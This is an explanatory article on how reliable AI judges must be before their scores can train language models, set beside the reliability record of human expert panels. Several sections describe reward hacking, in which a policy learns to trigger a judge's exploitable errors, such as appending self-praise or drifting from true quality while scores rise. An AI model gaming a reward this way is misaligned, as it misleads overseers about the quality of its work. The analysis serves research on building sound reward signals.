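# How reliable an AI judge must be before its scores can serve as a training reward

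## What an AI judge does when it supplies the reward

An AI judge is an AI model that scores the outputs of another model, or accepts some and rejects others. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use judges to compare finished systems and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

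When a task has an answer key, a simple program can score the answers by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running code against tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses such rules wherever it can because they are hard to manipulate, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But much of what people want from a model has no answer key, such as a story, a letter of condolence or advice about a rash. Human raters could score these, but not fast enough to keep up with training. One model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) produced 512 answers per training step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers in total. Those were mostly maths and code, so rules scored them.

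For years, developers usually got around this by collecting comparisons from human raters and using them to train a reward model. A reward model is also a judge, but it predicts the raters' preferences as a single number and gives no reasons. Developers now often prompt a general language model instead, which can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops number-only reward models and has the model in training judge its own outputs.

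### One training step

A common training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the group size is eight. The policy writes eight different answers to one question, and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

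advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A language model writes in small pieces of text, each with some probability, and the update uses the same advantage to raise or lower the probability of every piece in an answer. The algorithm doesn't identify which sentence earned the score, so if an answer scored well because of its last line, the update reinforces the rest of it to the same degree.

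Two things usually limit how far GRPO training changes the model. GRPO caps how much any single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and most versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the one that training started from.

In this example, the judge can only accept (1) or reject (0), and it makes one mistake. The table shows the arithmetic for four groups.

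| Group of eight answers | Average score | Advantage of good answers | Advantage of the wrongly accepted answer | Advantage of rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two good, no mistake | 0.25 | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Two good, one bad answer accepted | 0.375 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None good, no mistake | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| None good, one bad answer accepted | 0.125 | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |

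In the second row, training strongly encourages the bad answer instead of mildly discouraging it. The bad answer gets a third of all the encouragement in the group, and the two good answers get less than they otherwise would.

The last two rows matter more, I think it is fair to say of any judge that works on hard questions.

When the judge correctly rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, which *RePO* (2025) describes as a frequent problem on tasks that are too easy or too hard. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the eight, that answer receives the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and training reinforces a bad answer.

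### Forms of judging

Accept-or-reject verdicts suit questions with one right answer that can be worded many ways. But when every answer to a question gets the same verdict, the model learns nothing from them. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature the company is now retiring, recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, so that the training algorithm can detect small improvements.

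An AI judge can supply the reward by scoring each answer or by comparing answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers from 0 to 9. They used the expected score as the reward to separate answers more finely, so a judge that puts 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. They also tried a judge that only compares two answers at a time, where each answer's reward is its share of wins against the other seven. Training then took roughly six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) uses a comparison that takes less compute, in which the judge compares each output with one fixed reference answer and returns −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better.

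A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, usually written for the particular question. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential ones (facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid), important ones, optional ones such as style, and pitfalls, and give each a weight. For a question about chest pain, an essential criterion might be that the answer tells the reader when to call an ambulance. The reward is a weighted total or a plain average. In *SIGMA* (2026), the judge checks one criterion per call and is told to ignore every other quality of the response, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets. Judging this way can be cheap. A small run in *Autorubric* (2026), with about seven criteria per question and some 12,800 answers, cost about $12 in judging.

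Rubrics also add another source of error. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) looks at questions that the available evidence cannot answer, so an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient. Some AI-written rubrics give more credit to an unsupported inference than to that admission. Even if a judge applies such a rubric perfectly, its scores train the policy to make unsupported inferences.

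The designer also has to decide whether to show the judge a reference answer. With one, the judge's task is closer to matching than to evaluating. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes both arrangements. A judge with a reference answer can accept correct responses that a rigid rule would reject over formatting, while a reward model without one can handle a broader range of requests. References take effort to produce, and a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference may lose marks. References can help even when only the writer of the rubric sees them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, cites a result in which policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without them.

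### What a score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true reward + repeatable error + random error

The true reward is the score an output would get if it were assessed perfectly against what the designer wants. By this definition, a bad rubric is a source of error even if the judge follows it exactly.

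Random error does not depend on any feature of the output, so the policy cannot learn to cause it. In training, it pushes some good answers down and some bad ones up. These pushes tend to cancel over many groups, but they slow learning.

Repeatable error recurs whenever the output or the question has some feature. Suppose the examiner is too strict with everyone on one particular route. That is unfair, but candidates do not choose their route. GRPO is partly protected against errors of this sort, because all eight answers respond to the same question: if the judge takes one point off each of them, the group average falls by one point as well and the advantages stay as they were. (With accept-or-reject verdicts the protection is weaker, since a judge that is too strict on a question may reject all eight answers and leave nothing to learn from.)

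An exploitable error is a repeatable error in the policy's favour that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, a driving examiner might give credit for a large head turn toward the mirror, whether or not the driver sees anything, and driving schools might then start to teach the head turn. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the judge. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable only if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A flaw triggered only by a bizarre string of symbols may do no harm during a whole run if the policy never writes that string.

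Mistakes by an accept-or-reject judge can also be sorted by direction. A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs rejected. Rates that look low can still do damage when good answers are rare. Suppose a judge with both rates at 10% scores 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 50 are good. It accepts 45 good answers and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the answers it rewards are wrong.

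How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects or trains outputs for a high score. Picking the best of a thousand answers applies much more pressure than picking the better of two. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the pressure by the number of training steps and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Optimizing a policy hard enough against a judge may lead to reward hacking, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness. During training, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, got worse. In the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, which limited how long the policy was optimized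 against them.

### Why comparing finished systems is the easier job

The natural way to check a judge is to give it a fixed set of answers and see whether it agrees with experts. OpenAI advises users to verify that a grader ranks answers in the same order as human experts do. A judge that passes may be adequate for comparing two finished systems, because neither system was trained on that judge's scores and the comparison uses only average scores, which a rare mistake barely changes.

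Suppose a judge adds one point to any answer that ends by praising itself, and one answer in a thousand does so. In a comparison between systems, this flaw shifts a system's average by a thousandth of a point. But training on the judge's scores can make such answers common. With 512 answers per step, one appears about every second step. If the bonus lifts it above its group's average, the update makes the whole answer more likely, including the praise, so self-praising answers appear slightly more often. Eventually all eight answers in a group may contain the praise. Subtracting the group's average then cancels the bonus, but any answer that leaves the praise out starts a point behind.

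Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for automatic checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, while a policy's outputs shift as it trains. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' agreement scores on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how useful the judges were in training.

Nobody can observe the true reward on open-ended tasks, so it is hard to work out how reliable a judge must be before its scores can serve as a reward by looking at AI judges alone. Human panels have had the same difficulty for much longer. Wine judges, gymnastics and figure skating judges, essay markers and peer reviewers all score work that has no answer key, and the people they score have good reason to find out what earns marks. Their record shows how much error institutions have tolerated when the results mattered, and what they tried when the error became too much. That level of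 error is probably too high for an AI judge, because a policy in training makes far more attempts than a human competitor. A figure skater performs for a panel a limited number of times in a season, whereas the policies that Liu and colleagues trained submitted at least 1.2 million answers to their judges in about five days.

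## How a judge's reliability is measured

The statistics researchers use for panels of human raters also work for AI judges, because the arithmetic is the same. Many of these statistics come from educational and psychological testing, where the rater is usually a teacher or an examiner.

Intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater repeats its own score for the same item. This is awkward to measure with people, because an examiner may remember the essay, but with an AI judge it takes only a second call. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same item. Validity is how closely scores match the truth, which for a reward means the true reward. A researcher can calculate both kinds of reliability from the scores alone, but measuring validity requires a source of correct answers. On open-ended tasks, that source is usually a group of human experts, who also make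 errors.

A judge can have perfect reliability and no validity. Suppose a judge scores each answer by its word count. It gives the same answer the same score every time, a second copy gives identical scores, and it never confuses a long answer with a short one. But if length is unrelated to quality, these scores don't measure how good an answer is.

A judge that gives every answer a 7 repeats itself perfectly but can't tell any two answers apart. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) separates agreement (how close the scores are) from reliability (how well the scores distinguish the items). The judge that always gives a 7 has perfect agreement and no reliability. As a reward it is harmless, since every advantage is zero, whereas a judge that scores answers by counting words would train the policy to write longer ones.

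Real judges can be consistent and still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven AI judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, and others made the claim overreach, which human annotators confirmed. When the judges were set to be about equally consistent, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A consistency check alone would have missed the second result.

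### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = item variance ÷ (item variance + error variance)

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of values. Suppose a judge scores five answers, each to a different question, and scores each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 10.

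| Answer | First score | Second score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The two scores in each pair lie one point either side of their average, so the error variance is 2. The five averages have a variance of 10. Averaging two scores halves the error variance, so error accounts for 1 of the 10 and the item variance is 9. The intraclass correlation is 9 ÷ (9 + 2), or 0.82.

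Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the standard formula, (B − W) ÷ (B + (k − 1)W), where k is the number of scores per item, W is the average variance within an item (2 in the table) and B is k times the variance of the item averages (20 in the table). The coefficient is 0.5 or lower when the error variance is at least as large as the item variance. Researchers often call values above 0.8 or 0.9 good or excellent, but Liljequist and colleagues add that whether a value is good enough depends on what the scores are for.

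One rater may be stricter than another. Suppose one rater gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives the same answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically but disagree by three points on every one. The consistency version of the coefficient ignores differences in strictness and is 1 here, while the absolute agreement version counts them as error and is 0.36.

Which version matters for a reward depends on whether the same judge scores every answer in a group. If one judge scores all eight answers in a GRPO group, its strictness cancels out, so consistency is enough. If different judges score answers in the same group, an answer can score higher than the others because its judge was more lenient.

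### Kappa

Accept-or-reject verdicts need a different measure, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. If each had accepted 90% at random, they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

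The two raters often disagree about which answers to reject. Each rejects ten, but they reject only five of the same ones. On hard questions, judges can disagree in the same way about which answers to accept. Two judges that each accept 10% of answers can agree 90% of the time, yet only a third of the answers accepted by at least one judge are accepted by both.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank two pairs of raters in opposite orders. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85%, less than the two raters above, but their kappa is higher, at 0.69. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree by chance less often than the earlier pair.

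Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. The figure of 0.44 is Cohen's kappa, the common version, which calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate. Another version sets chance agreement at 50%, as if both raters tossed a fair coin, and gives a kappa of 0.80 for the same 100 answers. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

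For ordered grades, plain kappa has the drawback that a near miss counts as much as a wild one. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with its size, usually the square of the distance between the two grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters grade essays as poor, fair or good, each uses every grade a third of the time, and they disagree on 30% of the essays. Plain kappa is 0.55 regardless of which grades they disagree between. With squared weights, kappa is 0.78 if every disagreement is between neighbouring grades, and 0.10 if every one is between poor and good. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes the squared version as a standard measure in automated essay scoring.

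### What averaging several ratings does

Averaging is the obvious remedy for an unreliable rater. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings, R_k, from the reliability of a single rating, R:

R_k = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.8. A reliability of 0.5 means that item variance and error variance are equal. Averaging four ratings leaves the item variance unchanged and cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the reliability becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Further gains take increasingly more ratings, with nine needed to reach 0.9 and 19 to reach 0.95.

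The formula holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. If half of each rater's error variance comes from mistakes that all the raters share, such as overrating confident prose, averaging can't reduce that half. With four ratings, the share of variance that reflects true quality then rises from 0.5 to 0.62 instead of 0.8, and adding more ratings can't raise it above 0.67.

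The usual calculation would miss this problem because it cannot distinguish a mistake the raters share from a real difference between items. In this example, the intraclass correlation between raters would be 0.75, and the formula would then predict a reliability of 0.92 for the average of four raters. This overestimate matters particularly for AI panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

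### Splitting the error by source

Spearman–Brown treats error as a single quantity, whereas generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits it by source. If every rater scores every item on several occasions, the variance divides into seven parts. Three come from the item, the rater and the occasion, three come from the pairings of these, and the seventh is the remaining variance. The rater-by-item part, for example, reflects one rater liking a particular essay more than other raters do.

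Sunkavalli applied a version of this to 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national school exam. Twelve AI judges scored every essay three times.

| Source of variance | Share of total | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | Nothing (this is what the scores are for) |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% | Comparing essays on one topic |
| Some judges are stricter overall | 16.7% | More judges, or one judge for every essay compared |
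| Some judges are stricter on certain topics | 1.0% | More judges, or one judge and one topic |
| A judge favours a particular essay | 14.3% | More judges only |
| The same judge's score changes between calls | 7.8% | More calls or more judges |

These shares make it possible to predict how well other designs would do. Suppose one judge compares essays on the same topic, so that its strictness cancels. With a single call per essay, the reliability is 56.7 ÷ (56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.72. Ten calls raise it to 0.79, and an unlimited number of calls would only reach 0.80, since the judge's fondness for particular essays is still there. Four judges with one call each reach 0.91. (This assumes that their preferences are independent.)

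Even a reliability of 0.91 does not mean the scores are valid. If all twelve judges overrate the same essay, the calculation counts their shared error as a real difference between essays. Sunkavalli concludes that when calls are repeated, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

Adding test questions doesn't remove every kind of error either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to comparisons between AI systems, where a judge may favour one system's style. Only adding judges reduces that part of the error. Measuring each part separately also takes repeated runs, because one run per judge isn't enough to distinguish a judge's stable preference for one system's answer to a particular question from random variation between calls.

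### Why a reward needs reliability within a group

The intraclass correlation depends on the items as well as the judge. In the table of five answers above, each answer came from a different question, and the averages ran from 1 to 9. Suppose the same judge scores five answers to one question, and its pairs of scores are 2 and 4, 5 and 3, 4 and 6, 7 and 5, and 6 and 8. Each pair still differs by two points, so the error variance is still 2, but the averages run from 3 to 7. The variance of the averages is 2.5, of which 1 is error that remains after averaging two scores, so the item variance is 1.5. The intraclass correlation is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.43.

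The judge is exactly as precise as it was when the coefficient was 0.82. The coefficient is lower here because the answers are more alike, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Averaging six scores per answer would bring it back to 0.82. If the answers were closer still, with an item variance of 0.5, the coefficient for a single score would be 0.2, and reaching 0.82 would take 18 scores per answer.

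*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a judge's reliability coefficient can vary widely even when its error rate stays the same. Zhu had an AI judge check short science answers against ten-point checklists, and the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. The reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 across these sets. The coefficient was also nearly the same with 10% of verdicts wrong (0.451) as with 20% wrong on a more varied set (0.457). Zhu recommends reporting how much the judged items vary alongside any such coefficient.

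GRPO training is at the hard end of this range. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, so it discards anything the judge gets right about differences between questions. Only the differences among one policy's answers to the same question remain, and those answers are often similar. If training makes them more similar, the coefficient falls further even if the judge does not change.

A judge's agreement with reference scores across all responses can overstate how well it compares responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), an AI judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because most of the variance (74% of the judge's and 81% of the reference's) was between prompts.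 Picking the response the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved.

Part of that loss came from the score scale. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. In a separate test on pairs of responses, asking the judge to pick the better one instead of scoring each raised the share captured from 21% to 61%.

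A judge can also do well on a fixed test set but barely distinguish between the answers in a training group. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge with strong test accuracy gave almost the same score to all four answers in each of the eight groups examined, though eight is a small sample.

Developers can directly measure a judge's reliability within a group of answers to the same prompt. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, describes a test that needs no human labels. The judge scores each answer in the group several times. Variation between repeated scores for one answer is noise, and stable differences between answers are signal. The developers divide the standard deviation of the signal by that of the noise. A ratio of 1 is equivalent to an intraclass correlation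 of 0.5 within the group, and a ratio of 2 to 0.8.

They use the ratio to reject judge set-ups whose scores are mostly noise. The word-counting judge would pass this test because its scores have no noise. They still rely on human experts to determine whether a judge rewards the right things.

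## How reliable panels of human experts are

Human experts are often unreliable too, even when medals, careers or grants depend on their scores. The best evidence comes from organisers who gave a judge the same item twice without saying so, or sent it to two panels that didn't know of each other. Both tests are rare, because a gymnast performs a routine only once and few funders will pay for two full reviews of one application. Most fields therefore have decent figures either for how consistent a single judge is or for how well separate panels agree, but not for both.

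### Wine

The consistency of wine judges is unusually easy to test, because one bottle fills several glasses and a judge can't see which glasses came from it. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges each year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

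That standard is demanding, because a judge who puts a wine in its usual medal group 80% of the time will do so three times in a row only 51% of the time. But Hodgson also used an analysis of variance to split the variation in whole panels' scores by source, and found that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) found slightly better consistency. In four tastings with hidden repeats, about a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and about two thirds came within two. The ratings were closer together than chance alone would have produced, but in a flight of six wines, two ranks can separate first place from third.

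Trained tasters in Australia did better, at least on an easier test. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores over 15 years from 571 people, mostly winemakers, who took an advanced tasting course. The tasters knew they were being tested but not which glasses were repeats. About two thirds showed a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, and about half did for white wines. A significant correlation only means that the match is unlikely to be luck, so this standard is much easier to meet than staying within one medal group. Combining three tasters' scores made them more consistent for reds, but the effect was less clear for whites.

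Gawel and Godden suggest that the tasters may have scored reds more consistently because they used colour as a cue. This often works because deep colour tends to go with flavour in red wine, but it would stop working if winemakers learned to make their wines darker without making them better.

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, argues that expertise requires judges to agree both with their own earlier scores and with each other. Hidden repeats, in which a judge unknowingly scores the same item again, directly test only whether judges agree with themselves. Most other fields have measured only agreement between judges.

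### Gymnastics

A correct score is defined more exactly in gymnastics than in wine judging. A rulebook lists the deductions for each fault, and execution judges give a score from 0 to 10. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) modelled the errors in these scores using data from 21 international competitions in the 2013 to 2016 Olympic cycle. The data included 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics alone.

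Since nobody knows the true score of a routine, they used the panel's median mark, adding the marks of extra judges and later video reviews where these existed. They then grouped routines by that median and measured how widely the individual marks spread around it. The spread shrinks as the routines get better, and an exponential curve fits it closely:

typical error = α + βe^(γ × median mark)

The three constants differ by apparatus. Pommel horse, for example, is harder to judge than vault or floor exercise. To rate a judge, they divide each of the judge's errors by the typical error for a routine of that standard, then take the root mean square. A perfect judge gets 0 and an average one gets about 1. If the typical error is 0.3 points for a mediocre routine and 0.1 for an excellent one, a judge who is 0.3 points off has made an ordinary mistake on the first and a bad one on the second.

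Judges are relatively accurate on vault, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to rank the gymnasts correctly. Mercier and Heiniger point out that many gymnasts perform the same jumps at a similar standard, so the differences between them are small as well. The same problem arises when a GRPO reward is used to score eight similar answers to one question.

The international federation also hand-picked "reference judges" and gave them extra power over the final score. They were no more accurate than the ordinary panel judges in artistic gymnastics, and in the other disciplines they were either indistinguishable or less accurate. Officials evidently found it hard to identify the best judges without measuring their accuracy.

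Because this method compares each judge with the panel's own scores, it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share, and a judge who is the only one to notice a bent knee appears to be wrong.

### Peer review of papers and grants

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The conference had grown more than fivefold, but the committees disagreed about a similar share of the papers, 23.0%.

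The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but because both rejected most papers, they would have agreed on 65% by accepting papers at random at the same rate. Kappa is therefore only about 0.34. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

Agreement was worse for the most selective decisions. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. These choices also depend on how broadly interesting a paper is, which may be more a matter of taste. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and those on the other flagged 22, with three papers in common.

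Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved, the reviewers said in 48% of replies that the paper could have gone either way. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. So a unanimous decision can still depend on which reviewers a paper was assigned.

Agreement between committees overstates how reliable a single reviewer is, because each committee averages several reviewers' scores. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. With three reviewers per committee, inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.31 for a single reviewer before the replies and discussion.

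A different measurement gives nearly the same figure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to check how often two reviewers agree about which of two papers is better. They agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of r agree on a share 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs, so 61% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.34.

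Cortes and Lawrence estimate a higher reliability. Their model splits each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general strictness (0.24), and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). With strictness removed, half of the variance is personal opinion, which implies a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. I think this comparison is too generous, since each committee's score was an average of several reviewers, and averages of three independent reviewers with a reliability of 0.50 should correlate at 0.75. Their simulation of three reviewers also predicted that the committees would share about 63% of accepted papers. They shared about 50%, although the sample is small enough for luck to explain that gap. Reviewers on the same committee may influence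 each other, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

Grant reviewers are about as reliable as conference reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At those values, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. In the paper's own data, which cover 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, the intraclass correlation for the panel's average score was between 0.50 and 0.65.

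They also examined the sources of the disagreement. Only 3.1% of the variation in how far reviewers strayed from the panel's average came from some reviewers habitually straying more than others, while 24.1% came from some applications dividing reviewers more. Most of the rest had no identifiable source. Removing the most erratic reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

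This disagreement comes partly from stable differences of opinion and partly from reviewers' scores changing from one week to the next. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score short written summaries of proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. For a proposal without weaknesses, the intraclass correlation between first and second scores averaged 0.52 across six criteria. Because all the reviewers were scoring the same proposal, this means that about half of the variation between them persisted. For three versions with weaknesses, the averages ran from 0.31 to 0.47.

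### Essays and biopsies

Essay markers usually agree better than peer reviewers. *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays* (Shermis and Hamner, 2012) used eight sets of school essays from American state tests, with two human raters for each essay. Weighted kappa between the raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 across the sets. Testing organisations train their raters on a scoring guide, and a rater may mark hundreds of answers to the same question. The essays also vary a lot in quality, which raises kappa and similar coefficients. Conference submissions vary less, because the professionals who write them have mostly weeded out their worst work.

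Medicine is one of the few fields with figures for both how often experts repeat their own judgments and how often they agree with each other. Elmore and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' Diagnosis of Invasive Melanoma and Melanocytic Proliferations*, asked 187 American pathologists to sort skin biopsies into five classes, from harmless moles (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V). Some of them saw the same slides again at least eight months later. They repeated their first choice 77% of the time when it was class I, 35% for class II, about 60% for classes III and IV, and 83% for class V. Agreement between different pathologists was lower on average and followed a similar pattern.

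Unlike peer reviewers' judgments, the pathologists' diagnoses could also be compared with a reference diagnosis agreed by a panel of experienced specialists. They matched it in 92% of class I cases but only 25% of class II cases.

### The figures side by side

| Field | Task | Statistic | Intra-rater value | Inter-rater value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine, California | Score three glasses of one wine | Share of judges who stay in one medal group | About 10% | Not measured this way |
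| Wine, Australia | Score the same wine twice | Share of tasters with a significant correlation | About 2/3 (red), 1/2 (white) | Not measured this way |
| Gymnastics | Mark a routine's execution | Spread around the panel's median | None, as each routine happens once | Spread shrinks as routines improve |
| Conference papers, 2021 | Accept or reject | Kappa between committees | None | 0.34 |
| Conference papers, 2021 | Score a paper | Correlation between committee averages | None | 0.59 |
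| Conference papers, 2017–2025 | Pick the better of two | Share of pairs on which two reviewers agree | None | 61% |
| Grants, earlier studies | Score an application | Intraclass correlation, one reviewer | None | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Grants, Norway | Score an application | Intraclass correlation, panel average | None | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Grants, simulated | Score one summary twice | Intraclass correlation across reviewers | 0.31 to 0.52 | Not comparable |
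| School essays | Grade an essay | Weighted kappa, two raters | None | 0.61 to 0.85 |
| Skin biopsies | Choose one of five classes | Share of repeat diagnoses that match | 35% to 83% | Lower on average |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank the fields. The Norwegian panels look about twice as reliable as the reviewers in earlier grant studies, mostly because their scores are averaged over several reviewers. Weighted kappa on essay grades also isn't comparable with plain kappa on accept-or-reject decisions. I left Schmaling and Gallo's inter-rater coefficients (0.26 to 0.61) out of the table because they describe agreement about the six criteria within one proposal, not about which proposals are better.

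The fairest way to compare paper and grant review is by the reliability of a single reviewer. Estimates for both are low, at around 0.3, which means that more than two thirds of the variation in one reviewer's scores is not shared with other reviewers.

### Agreement is worst in the middle

Some of these studies suggest that experts agree more about bad work than about good work. Hodgson found that wine judges were more consistent in what they disliked than in what they liked. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' scores correlated weakly with later citations among rejected papers (0.22) and hardly at all among accepted ones (0.05). Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, and accepted papers' scores may be too similar for a correlation to show up.

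Gymnastics and the simulated grant reviews show the opposite pattern. In the grant reviews, about 55% of reviewers gave the flawless proposal the same overall score, compared with 29% for the proposal with two weaknesses.

These results are easier to reconcile if agreement is high for the best and worst cases and low for those in between. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in a companion paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared eight sports and found that judges usually disagree most about mediocre performances. In diving, where a failed dive can score close to zero, judges agree about the worst dives as well as the best. Gymnasts almost never score that low, so the gymnastics data contain only the middle and the top. The biopsy diagnoses follow the same pattern and are most reliable in the first and last classes.

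This is partly because a superb routine has few faults for judges to miss, and a disastrous one leaves them little to assess. It is also partly arithmetic, because if the median mark is almost 10, at least half of the panel must have given marks in the narrow range from the median to 10.

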